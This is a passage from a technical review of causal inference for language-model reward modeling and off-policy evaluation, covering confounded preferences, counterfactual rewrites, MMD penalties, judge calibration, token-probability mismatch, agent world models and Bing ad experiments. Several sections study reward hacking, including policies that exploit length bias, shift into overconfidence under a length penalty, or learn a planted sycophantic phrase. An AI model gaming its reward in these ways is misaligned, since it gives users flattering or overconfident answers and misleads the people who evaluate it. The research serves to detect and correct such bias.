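Conflicting pairs are harder even without correlation in training, so it is fairest to compare results within each column. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered performance by 1.7 points on similar pairs and 6.7 points on conflicting ones. If the differences are normally distributed, the two qualities conflict in half of the pairs at a correlation of 0 but in only 14 percent at 0.9, which leaves few examples of how people trade one against the other. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the two scores have a correlation of 0.63.

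A second experiment simulated confounding with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. Simulated labelers cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often each labeler's prompts matched that labeler's aim. The base model took the labeler's aim as an extra input. A multihead model learned one shared representation of the text and a separate score for each aim. An adversarial model also trained this representation to make the labeler's aim hard to guess from it.

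When 90 percent of prompts matched the labeler's aim, accuracy on mismatched prompts was 55.9 percent for the base model, 56.3 for the multihead model and 58.9 for the adversarial model. When every prompt matched, all three scored between 53 and 55 percent, and the adversarial model did worst. This fits the theory, since changing the architecture can't replace comparisons missing from the data. The experiments also gave the models each labeler's aim, information that developers seldom have. Both experiments used fixed pairs and trained no policy.

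### Assigning texts to readers at random

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) defines a language model's value as the average response if random people read random texts from it. People who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so ordinary ratings can overstate how much other people would like those posts. In a crowdsourced dataset, annotators don't choose what they read, and assigning texts to them at random removes this kind of confounding.

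Their method, causal preference optimization (CPO), trains a language model to maximize an importance-weighted average of the randomized ratings. A doubly robust variant, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model that predicts ratings and uses the randomized ratings to correct that model's errors. With this correction, the outcome model can learn from a larger, confounded dataset. Lin and colleagues compared both methods with a baseline that relied on the outcome model alone, much as RLHF relies on a reward model.

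They trained Llama 2 7B to write less hateful comments and, separately, to write texts that would increase support for Hong Kong during its 2019–2020 protests. GPT-4 judged the results on 2,000 prompts per task. DR-CPO significantly outperformed the baseline on hate speech. On the Hong Kong texts, where ratings were hard to predict, CPO significantly outperformed the baseline and also beat DR-CPO. When the researchers reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating used to train the outcome models, the baseline became significantly worse, while DR-CPO improved.

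The improvement is puzzling because an outcome model that predicts the exact opposite of the truth has errors twice as large as the ratings themselves, which should make DR-CPO noisier. Lin and colleagues leave this result for future work. Their judge, GPT-4, was also weak. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.17. The guarantee against bias relies on knowing the probability of assigning each text, but the experiments used estimates from a fine-tuned language model. A fixed collection of texts gives zero probability to anything new, so without those estimates there would be no overlap for newly written text.

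### Creating pairs that differ in one attribute

Developers can also try to create the comparisons that are missing from their data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing responses to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and each new pair gets a label favoring the better version.
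3. The researchers attach pairs of responses to an unrelated question and label them as ties, since neither response answers it.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or finds uncertain, and train on these together with the original comparisons.

For a tie, the loss is −½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest when the scores are equal. The method doesn't require a list of nuisance attributes, but it depends on a language model's judgment of what quality consists of.

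On RewardBench, a benchmark of fixed comparisons, a standard reward model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1 percent, an earlier augmentation method called RRM scored 83.5 percent, and Crome scored 85.5 percent. Crome was more accurate than RRM on safety comparisons (84.1 percent against 73.1) but less accurate on difficult chat comparisons (65.8 against 69.2).

Srivastava and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, with GPT-4 comparing the responses that Crome and the standard reward model selected. Crome won 28 percent of comparisons and lost 14 percent with 4 candidates, and won 45 percent and lost 22 percent with 32. It won about 67 percent of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its lead grew because there were fewer ties. Choosing from 32 candidates is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, and the researchers did not train a policy against the reward model.

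### Rewriting changes more than one thing

Crome's pairs isolate an attribute only if the rewriter changes nothing else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that rewriters often change other things too, such as grammar and formatting. When they asked a language model to reverse the sentiment of responses and then reverse it back, the reward scores did not return to their original distribution.

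To correct for this, they compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1 point to a reward model's score and typos subtract 2. A positive response with typos scores 5. Its negative rewrite, which also fixes the typos, scores 6, so a direct comparison suggests that positive sentiment lowers the score by 1. Rewriting again gives a positive response without typos, which scores 7. The difference between the two rewrites is 1, the correct effect.

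This works on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the target attribute in the reward. The first condition may not hold. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge gave direct rewrites an average score of 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one.

Crome trains on pairs of an original response and a single rewrite, the kind of comparison that was misleading in the typo example. Some side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel, because the rewrite wins when it improves the response and loses when it worsens it. But if improving a response also makes it longer and worsening it makes it shorter, both kinds of pair teach the reward model to favor length. The ties on unrelated questions are meant to counteract this, and they raised benchmark scores. However, a reward model could still score the tied responses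 equally by learning to ignore length only when neither response fits the question.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that their approach can recover the true causes of quality, but they assume perfect rewrites and nuisance attributes that don't change when quality does. They acknowledge elsewhere that making a response clearer can change its length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) argues that such methods, including Crome, typically lack rigorous guarantees.

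### Penalizing dependence on a nuisance attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid rewriting altogether. They choose a nuisance attribute, sort responses into groups by its value, and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across groups. The training loss is

usual reward-model loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′), summed over pairs of groups

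Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. A "conditional" version applies an MMD penalty separately to the responses people chose and those they rejected.

Their goal is *counterfactual invariance*: changing only the nuisance attribute would never change the score. Under their causal graph, equal distributions are necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, a reward model could add a point for length on half of all topics and subtract a point on the other half, giving long and short responses the same overall distribution of scores. The penalty can also remove credit for real quality if long responses are better on average.

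Unlike the Crome study, this one trained policies against the reward models. In its sycophancy test, 80 percent of preferred responses began with "Yes, you are right." The researchers sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 93 percent with an ordinary reward model, 63 percent with the unconditional penalty and 20 percent with the conditional one.

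The measure exaggerates the change. If every prompt had the same rate and the samples were independent, a fall from 93 to 20 percent would mean that the share of responses containing the phrase fell only from 99.8 to 96.8 percent. The user in the prompts also suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test shows that the penalty can weaken a habit the researchers planted and named, but it provides little evidence about whether the penalty stops a model from endorsing false beliefs.

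Results on product and film reviews were mixed. The researchers built datasets in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as price or music, and measured how much that concept influenced the policy's judgment of other reviews. The conditional penalty usually reduced this bias most. But on film reviews that mentioned the concept, average accuracy was 58 percent with the conditional penalty, 74 percent with the ordinary reward model and 88 percent with the unconditional penalty. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty was more accurate than the unconditional one, so a developer would have to try both.

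Newer methods have continued to reduce dependence on length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between score and length, the lowest of the methods it compared but still substantial. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features inside the reward model. The model's average scores for mathematical answers hardly varied with length (standard deviation 0.03 across length groups). Both papers also report policies trained with their reward models.

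### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the doubly robust estimator to pairwise comparisons. They estimate how often people would prefer a response from π to one from π₀. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two recorded responses, with Z = 1 if the person preferred Y₁ and 0 otherwise. Let ĝ(a, b) be a model's predicted probability that people prefer a to b, and let w₁ and w₂ be the importance weights of the recorded responses. For a new response y from π, the estimate averages

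½ · [ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)] + ½ · (w₁ − w₂) · (Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂))

As in the version for single responses, either ĝ or the estimated π₀ can be wrong, but not both. The method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) also relaxes that model, by not specifying how differences in reward translate into choices.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on generated film reviews, where the true preference rate was 68.1 percent. Over 500 simulations, its error became small when they replaced only ĝ with random numbers or only π₀ with the wrong language model, but stayed large when they replaced both. They then trained policies to maximize the estimate. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, these policies beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5 to 98.5 percent. On general instructions unlike the training data, the method only matched the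 DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

The practical algorithm clips large importance weights, so the guarantee applies to it only approximately. Double robustness also can't correct flaws in the preferences, such as a habit of choosing long answers because they look thorough.

### Removing one bias can create another

A reward model that no longer favors length on old responses may still distort the length of a new policy's responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied how strongly it corrected a model's scores for length before using them as rewards. Without correction, the trained policy's responses became 35 percent shorter, and with full correction they became 34 percent longer. One intermediate setting changed length by only 4 percent, but the researchers had to train policies to find it.

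The policy can also exploit a different attribute. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model while subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The penalties shortened responses but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Another possible explanation is that shorter answers leave less room for caveats and reasoning.

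They prove that no score computed on a fixed distribution of responses can always distinguish a successful bias correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in that distribution, because the optimized policy produces a different distribution. They examined 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success.

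Their experiment used a simple length penalty, so it doesn't show that Crome or the MMD penalty fails in the same way. A convincing test would need to follow Lamparth and colleagues' recommendation to optimize against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies and measure correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Wang and colleagues did train policies, but in each experiment they measured only the bias they targeted and, at most, overall quality. Those measurements could miss a new bias that the judge shares.

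## Experiments: off-policy evaluation of language models

A hospital can't go back and treat last year's patients under a new rule, so it has to evaluate the rule from its records. A company with a new language model can usually run it on last year's prompts for a few dollars, but no one has judged the new responses yet. Collecting human labels takes time and money, and users can't react to responses they haven't seen. Old records are valuable mainly because people have already judged the responses in them.

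Developers therefore have options that a hospital lacks. They can reweight the logs without generating new responses. They can generate fresh responses and score them with a cheap judge, usually another language model, after *calibrating* it against a small set of trusted labels. They can also combine logs and fresh responses in a doubly robust estimator. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared all three approaches on the same prompts.

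### Reweighted logs against fresh responses

The comparison used 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 scored every response between 0 and 1, and these scores served as the ground truth. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

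To calibrate the judge, Landesberg and Narayan used a sample of GPT-5 scores to fit the curve that best predicts them from the judge's scores, under the rule that a higher judge score never lowers the prediction. A second version also used response length, because judges often reward long responses regardless of quality. The estimate for a new policy is the average prediction over its fresh responses. They repeated this 50 times for each of 25 combinations of sample size and share of responses with GPT-5 scores.

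| Method | Responses used | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized weighting | Logs | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Stabilized weighting | Logs | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Uncalibrated judge | Fresh | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge | Fresh | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated judge, with length | Fresh | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Both | 78.3% | 0.046 |
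| Doubly robust, stabilized weights, with length | Both | 94.1% | 0.026 |

Both methods that used only logs did worse than guessing, which would put 50 percent of the pairs in the right order. The task wasn't especially hard, since four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy. The typical errors exclude that policy.

Most of the improvement in ranking came from the fresh responses, since even the uncalibrated judge ordered 90.9 percent of pairs correctly. Calibration mattered more for the estimated values, where it cut the typical error by almost three-quarters and made valid confidence intervals possible. The 95 percent intervals computed from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value, while those that allowed for error in the calibration curve contained it about 95 percent of the time.

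Adding the logs to the fresh responses did not improve the results. With 5,000 prompts and 250 GPT-5 labels, the calibrated judge ordered 99 percent of pairs correctly for about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything.

### Why better-looking weights did not help

The raw weights were nearly useless for the three policies that really differed from the logging policy. The effective sample sizes were 0.4 to 0.7 percent of the 4,961 logged responses, so the logged data were about as informative as 20 to 35 fresh responses.

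Landesberg and Narayan then stabilized the weights by replacing each raw weight with a smoothed one that depends only on the response's judge score. The effective sample sizes rose to between 82 and 95 percent. The ranking stayed close to random, although they had expected the estimates to improve with the effective sample sizes.

Effective sample size measures only how equal the weights are. If every response had a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be 100 percent, but the estimate would be the old model's average score, whichever new policy the developers wanted to evaluate. Weights with an effective sample size of E (as a fraction) can move an estimate away from that average by at most √(1/E − 1) standard deviations of the scores. This limit is 0.22 standard deviations for the changed system prompt, where E is 95.4 percent, and only 0.43 for the unhelpful policy. The stabilized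 estimates therefore had to stay close to the old model's average. This probably also explains their small typical error, since the policies other than the unhelpful one were of similar quality.

The explanation that Landesberg and Narayan give is a bound on how precise any importance-weighted estimate can be. Take a region of responses that are typical of the new policy. The new policy lands there with probability α and the old one with probability β. Weights in the region must average α/β for the reweighted logs to match the new policy, so their squares average at least (α/β)². Only a share β of the logs falls there. If σ is the smallest standard deviation of the scores for any given response in the region, the variance from these records alone is at least σ²·β·(α/β)²/n, and

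standard error ≥ σ · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²) / √n

The χ² factor accounts for uneven weights inside the region. Landesberg and Narayan define the region so that α is 0.9, and they advise against relying on logs when β is below 0.7. The value of β was 0.49 for the changed prompt, 0.26 for the unhelpful policy and 0.19 for the larger model.

Those shares alone can't account for the failure. With β at 0.19, the coverage term α/√β is about 2, so it only doubles the standard error. The total reported inflation is 24-fold for the larger model and 61-fold for the changed prompt, which had the best coverage of the three. Most of the inflation must come from uneven weights inside the region. The bound also assumes the true importance weights. Smoothing can avoid the large variance, but it introduces bias, and the smoothed weights are fitted to the raw ones, which contain very little information.

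### Identical models with different probabilities

The clone was the same model with the same prompt, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100 percent, but the raw figure was 26 percent.

The developers calculate a weight by feeding a logged response back through a model and adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the clone's result to nondeterminism in the hosting service and rounding differences in these sums. They found only one hosting company that scored existing text reliably, and the chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this function.

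Small discrepancies can cause this. Suppose the log probability of each token is off by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Over T tokens, the effective sample size falls to a fraction e^(−s²T) of the actual sample size. For a 500-token response, an effective sample size of 26 percent corresponds to an s of about 0.05, or an error of roughly 5 percent in each token's probability. At 2,000 tokens, the same error would reduce the effective sample size to 0.5 percent, and two copies of one model would look as different as two separate policies did in the experiment.

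Developers of reinforcement learning systems have run into the same problem on a larger scale. They usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute training updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and computers round after each step. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the result. If p is the probability that the training program gives a token, and ε is the difference between the two programs' log odds for it, the token's weight is

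p + (1 − p) · e^ε

When ε is 1, a token with p = 0.99 has a weight of 1.02, and one with p = 0.5 has a weight of 1.86. Most discrepancies are tiny. The large ones come mainly from *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through, which affects every later layer. In one such model after reinforcement learning, the mean squared weight of a single token was above 22. That implies an effective sample size below 6 percent of the actual one, even before multiplying any weights together.

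Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that the mismatch also changes during training. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose sharply at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. Most of the importance-sampling corrections they tried only delayed the collapse. Lowering the learning rate kept the mismatch small, so the mismatch depends on the model's current state in training and isn't fixed background noise. A developer who measures the mismatch for one version of a model can't assume it will be the same for the next.

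Their bound on the error in a training update grows with the square of response length. In their runs, average length rose quickly from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which would make the bound 9 to 16 times larger.

Trainers can cap extreme weights. Yu and colleagues cap each token's weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a setting. For all three models they trained, this gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks. The cap introduces bias, and the method adjusts each token given the text before it without adjusting for how likely that text was. Training can tolerate both problems if the updates still point in a useful direction, but estimating a policy's value requires the weight of the whole response.

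Recording each token's probability when it is sampled removes one source of error, because the old policy's probabilities don't have to be recomputed later. The new policy's probabilities still have to be computed by running it on the old text all at once, and the rounding differs from deployment, where it would generate one token at a time.

### Auditing the judge on the new policy

Fresh responses avoid the weights but depend on the judge. The calibration curve is a predictor fitted to the old policy's responses, so it can fail on new ones for the same reasons as a reward model. If f(S) is the predicted quality at judge score S, and Y is the true quality, then

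true value − estimated value = average of Y − f(S) over the new policy's responses

Landesberg and Narayan base a *transport audit* on this identity. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted labels on the new policy's own responses and testing whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, developers should recalibrate or decline to report a value.

The clone, the changed prompt and the larger model passed. The unhelpful policy failed because the calibrated judge scored it 0.31 too high on average, almost a third of the scale. The policy still ranked last. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini scored its own code 0.065 too high.

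An audit of this size catches large failures more reliably than small ones. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the developers audit four policies with 100 labels each. With the usual adjustment for running four tests, an average difference has to exceed about 0.05 to count as a failure. A true bias of 0.03 would pass about 84 percent of the time, and the gap between two successive models could easily be smaller than 0.03. A passing average can also hide errors that cancel out, such as overrating medical answers and underrating legal ones.

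Calibration has a further weakness when the new policy is much better or worse than the old one. Suppose a judge approves 80 percent of good responses and 20 percent of bad ones, and half of the old policy's responses are good. An approved response is then good 80 percent of the time and a rejected one 20 percent of the time. Now suppose 80 percent of the new policy's responses are good. The judge approves 68 percent of them, and the calibrated estimate is

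0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 61 percent

The estimate is 19 points too low even though the judge hasn't changed. Quality is a cause of the judge's verdict, so the chance of approval given quality can stay the same when the policy changes, but the chance that an approved response is good depends on how common good responses are. An older correction for imperfect tests therefore uses the chance of approval given quality. It subtracts the 20 percent false approval rate from the 68 percent overall approval rate, then divides by the 60-point difference between the approval rates for good and bad responses, which gives 80 percent.

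Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the trade-off on 9,999 preference pairs. When the calibration data had the same share of wins as the test data, their method's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the older correction. When they changed the share of wins in the calibration data from about half to 30 or 70 percent, their method was off by 0.14 while the older one stayed within 0.01. The same effect may account for part of the unhelpful policy's inflated score, because calibration pulls the estimate for a very bad policy towards the old average. The older correction, however, fails if the new policy's style changes how often the judge approves bad responses, and optimizing a policy against the judge would be expected to change that rate.

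The main experiment used GPT-5's scores as the true scores, so its results show only that a cheap model can stand in for a more expensive one from the same company on these prompts.

### Borrowing labels from similar responses

Sometimes developers have human labels for the old model's responses and none for the new one's. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, propose a way to correct the judge in this situation without calculating any token probabilities. They begin with the judge's average score for the new responses, then add a weighted average of the judge's errors on the old, labeled ones:

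estimate = average of ĝ(new response) + Σ wᵢ · [gᵢ − ĝ(old response i)]

Here ĝ is the judge's score and g is the human label. This has the form of a doubly robust estimator, but the weights come from *optimal transport*, which moves one distribution onto another over the smallest total distance. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the distance between two responses is the distance between their lists. Because the weights only have to add up to one, the unsmoothed version gives each new response the judge's error on its nearest labeled neighbor. In practice, Xiang and colleagues spread each match over several neighbors.

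The experiments tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A policy's value was its win rate against a pool of opponents, and the judge was a majority vote of small language models. The table shows the average error in percentage points over ten runs. "Unweighted correction" adds the judge's plain average error on the old responses.

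| Target policy | Unweighted correction | Estimated importance weights | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 9.7 | 12.3 | 6.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger judge used without correction, was off by 15 to 23 points. The evidence is strong for the two Chatbot Arena policies and weaker for the others, where OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across runs. The importance weights came from a classifier trained to tell the two sets of responses apart, so the comparison doesn't test exact weights.

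The consistency proof requires that the labeled responses cover every part of the embedding space that the new ones reach, and that the judge's error changes smoothly across that space, so its errors on two nearby responses must be similar. Responses can be similar in meaning and still violate this second assumption. Suppose a labeled response correctly says to take two tablets, and a new one says to take twelve. Their embeddings may be almost identical. If the judge approves both, its error is zero on the first and large on the second, but the method assigns zero error to the second as well. Policies optimized against a judge are especially likely to produce such cases.

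Xiang and colleagues report empirical support for the coverage assumption but not for the smoothness assumption. One check that bears indirectly on smoothness replaced the embedding model with counts of words and word pairs. With the majority-vote judge, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 1.3 to 0.7 points, but for GPT-4 it rose from 2.9 to 11.4, hardly better than the unweighted correction. The right measure of closeness evidently depends on the policy, and nobody can tell which is right without labels on the new responses. About a hundred such labels would also be enough for a transport audit.

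Adding old labels reduces the error bound slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of old labels and d is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. With ten directions, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many labels.

### Simulating an agent's environment

Fresh responses are easy to collect only if producing them has no consequences. Testing an agent that buys products or edits files requires a live environment, and some of its actions can't be undone. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the new agent inside a simulator, or *world model*, learned from the records of other agents.

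Liu and colleagues' system, ADWM, uses an encoder to compress each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. It generates the next 64 numbers from the history and the agent's latest action, starting with random noise and removing the noise in steps. An adapter converts these numbers into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats. They train the encoder from scratch because general-purpose embeddings can place two observations close together when they differ only by a negation. The same objection applies to the embeddings in OTROPE.

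The experiments tested ADWM on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping, with 256 to 744 logged episodes for each simulator. Each agent had five versions, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its actions replaced by random ones. Methods were compared by the rank correlation between estimated and actual scores, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. ADWM averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, ranging from 0.67 to 0.90. Self-normalized weighting averaged 0.48, a learned value function averaged 0.10, and the other methods were below zero.

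This test is easier than it sounds because more randomness almost always makes an agent worse. Liu and colleagues found this when the value function scored about 0.9 everywhere under the standard protocol. Its formula guaranteed that estimates would fall as randomness rose, and they had to remove that artifact. Only one of the six comparisons mixed two different trained agents, and ADWM scored 0.81 on it.

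The estimated values are far from the real ones. These are the results for two agents on the household tasks:

| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, actual success | 15.3% | 9.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First agent, estimate | 55.4% | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Second agent, actual success | 25.0% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Second agent, estimate | 79.2% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

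In the last column, both agents act completely at random, so they are the same policy. This policy never succeeded, but its estimated success rate was 54 percent with one simulator and 78 percent with the other.

Part of the problem may lie in the derivation. Once the history and the agent's action are fixed, the environment's response can't depend on what the agent will do later. For example, an online shop returns the same page whether or not the customer will know what to click. But ADWM multiplies the probability of each simulated observation o by a continuation factor, which favours observations that suit the new agent.

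The factor comes from an attempt to turn logged episodes into the new policy's episodes. The correct conversion multiplies each episode's probability by π/π₀ for every action. If one action remains after o, the continuation factor is then

Σ π₀(a | o) · [π(a | o) / π₀(a | o)] = Σ π(a | o) = 1

The same cancellation works backwards through any number of steps, so the factor is 1 for every observation and the simulation needs no steering. Liu and colleagues leave out the division by π₀ because the old policy's probabilities are often unknown, and they describe this as a way to keep simulated episodes close to the logged ones. The factor becomes Σ π₀(a | o) · π(a | o), which is large when both policies give the same action high probability. They conclude in their appendix that a perfect simulator would still reproduce the new policy's episodes exactly, but their proof drops the product of π₀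 terms at a step where it affects the result.

Suppose a search returns a clear page half the time and a confusing one otherwise. On the clear page, both policies click one link 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, so the factor is 0.82. On the confusing page, both choose evenly among ten links, so the factor is 0.1. The simulator would show the clear page 89 percent of the time. If the agent succeeds after 80 percent of clear pages and 10 percent of confusing ones, its true success rate is 45 percent, but the estimate is 72 percent.

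The guidance therefore biases the estimate unless the factor is the same for all observations, and a more accurate simulator wouldn't remove the bias. The bias can be downwards. For example, a dead end with a single button has a factor of 1, the highest possible, because both policies are certain to press that button.

It is unclear how much of the overestimation this explains. ADWM applies the guidance at reduced strength and looks only five steps ahead. Its training also counts successful episodes five times, and it scores a simulated episode by its best step, both of which could inflate the results. Removing the guidance lowered the rank correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30, so the guidance can improve the ranking while distorting the values. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the simulator's prediction error on held-out records and the accuracy of its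 estimates, so developers have no easy way to choose a good simulator before running the agent for real.

### Where logs are enough

Weights cause little trouble when a policy chooses from a short list. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that ranks a few candidate responses, which a person then puts in order of preference. The aim is to estimate how often a new model's first choice would match the person's. In simulations with seven candidates per prompt, and so 5,040 possible rankings of the full list, weighting by the probability of a complete ranking worked badly. But the person's preference doesn't depend on the order in which the model listed the candidates, so it is enough to weight by the probability of the set of candidates shown. If the person has ranked all seven, every weight is 1, and the person's ranking can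 be used directly to evaluate any other way of choosing among them.

Many decisions involving a language model have this form, such as which tool to call, which model should handle a request or which of several drafts to send. The log must record the choice that took effect and its probability. In one of the household episodes that Liu and colleagues logged, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the software sent it to a cabinet because no such command was available. The probability of an executed action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that the software would have converted into it. If there are only a few possible actions, developers can estimate this probability by sampling the model repeatedly at the same point and counting how often each action results.

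Off-policy evaluation of free text requires the new policy to be almost the same as the old one. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, only the clone met their coverage threshold of 70 percent. It reached 80 percent, and a perfect copy would have reached 90 percent. Rewriting the system prompt without changing the model lowered coverage to 49 percent and the raw effective sample size to 0.6 percent.

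## Deployed systems: advertising and recommendation

Advertising and recommendation platforms have tested off-policy evaluation longer than any other systems outside the laboratory. Their policies usually choose from a list of ads or products, or set a few numbers, so importance weights vary less than they do for free text. The companies record each decision and can add some randomness to it. They can also run a new policy on a share of live traffic to check the estimate from old records.

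### How a better click model can lose money

Bottou and colleagues studied the system that placed ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. When someone enters a query, the system finds the ads whose advertisers have bid on matching keywords. A statistical model estimates the probability that the user would click each ad in each position. The system multiplies this estimate by the bid to get the ad's rank score, then picks the arrangement with the highest total score. An ad can appear in the prominent "mainline" positions only if its score reaches a minimum called the *reserve*. Other ads can appear in the sidebar, where users notice them less. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have won the same placement.

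In the causal graph for one page, the user's intent leads to the query. The query and the advertisers' offers determine the eligible ads and their bids. The system calculates scores, which determine the prices and the *slate*, the set of ads shown and their positions. The slate and the user's intent lead to clicks, and clicks and prices lead to revenue. The scores and prices have no direct arrow to clicks because users see neither. Bing's engineers wrote most of the equations that the graph represents, but they didn't know how intent becomes a query or a click.

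The study considers adding the top ad's estimated click rate as an input when the click model estimates the click rate of the second mainline ad. To see how the two were related, Bottou and colleagues sampled 2,000 pages where the top ad's estimate was below 15 percent and 2,000 where it was higher. The table shows how often users clicked the second ad.

| Top ad's estimate | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
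|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 124 of 2,000 (6.2%) | 92 of 1,823 (5.0%) | 32 of 176 (18.2%) |
| High | 149 of 2,000 (7.5%) | 71 of 1,500 (4.7%) | 78 of 500 (15.6%) |

Users clicked the second ad more often overall when the top ad was strong, but less often within each group of pages with similar estimates for the second ad. The kidney-stone records show the same reversal. Here the likely confounder is the user's intent, because people who are shopping click more ads in every position. The second ad's estimate also depends on the query, so grouping the pages by that estimate removes some of the influence of intent. Within the groups, a strong top ad seems to draw clicks away from the second, but the counts are too small to establish this. All three differences are less than twice their standard errors.

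If the effect is real, the extra input would make the click model more accurate but could lose money. Suppose the second advertiser bids $2 and the reserve is 0.12. The old model estimates a click rate of 7 percent, so the ad scores 0.14 and appears in the mainline. The new model correctly estimates 5.5 percent, so the ad scores 0.11 and moves to the sidebar, where fewer people click it. The engineers could lower the reserve to compensate, but the table does not show what clicks and revenue would result.

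### Estimating the effect of a new reserve

To answer such questions, Bottou and colleagues randomized the reserve. On each page, the system multiplied the mainline reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between about 0.5 and 1.7. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of a different average reserve, they gave each page an importance weight based on its multiplier.

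An 18 percent cut in the reserves gives a weight of 1.19 to a page with a multiplier of 0.8 and a weight of 0.49 to a page with a multiplier of 1.2. The effective sample size is about 65 percent of the pages. For a 50 percent cut, it falls to about 0.5 percent, which is still equivalent to 100,000 pages. The weights stay manageable because the policies differ in only one random number per page.

During the same weeks, the researchers ran the 18 percent cut on another random share of traffic. The number of mainline ads, the number of clicks and the revenue closely matched the estimates. The randomization itself slightly increased the number of mainline ads but didn't significantly change clicks or revenue.

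The estimates came with two kinds of confidence interval. The researchers dropped the pages with the largest weights, using the fifth-largest weight as the cut-off. If W is the average weight after this step, the dropped pages represent a share 1 − W of what the new policy would do. If the outcome on any page lies between 0 and M, then, apart from sampling error,

estimate without those pages ≤ true value ≤ estimate without those pages + M · (1 − W)

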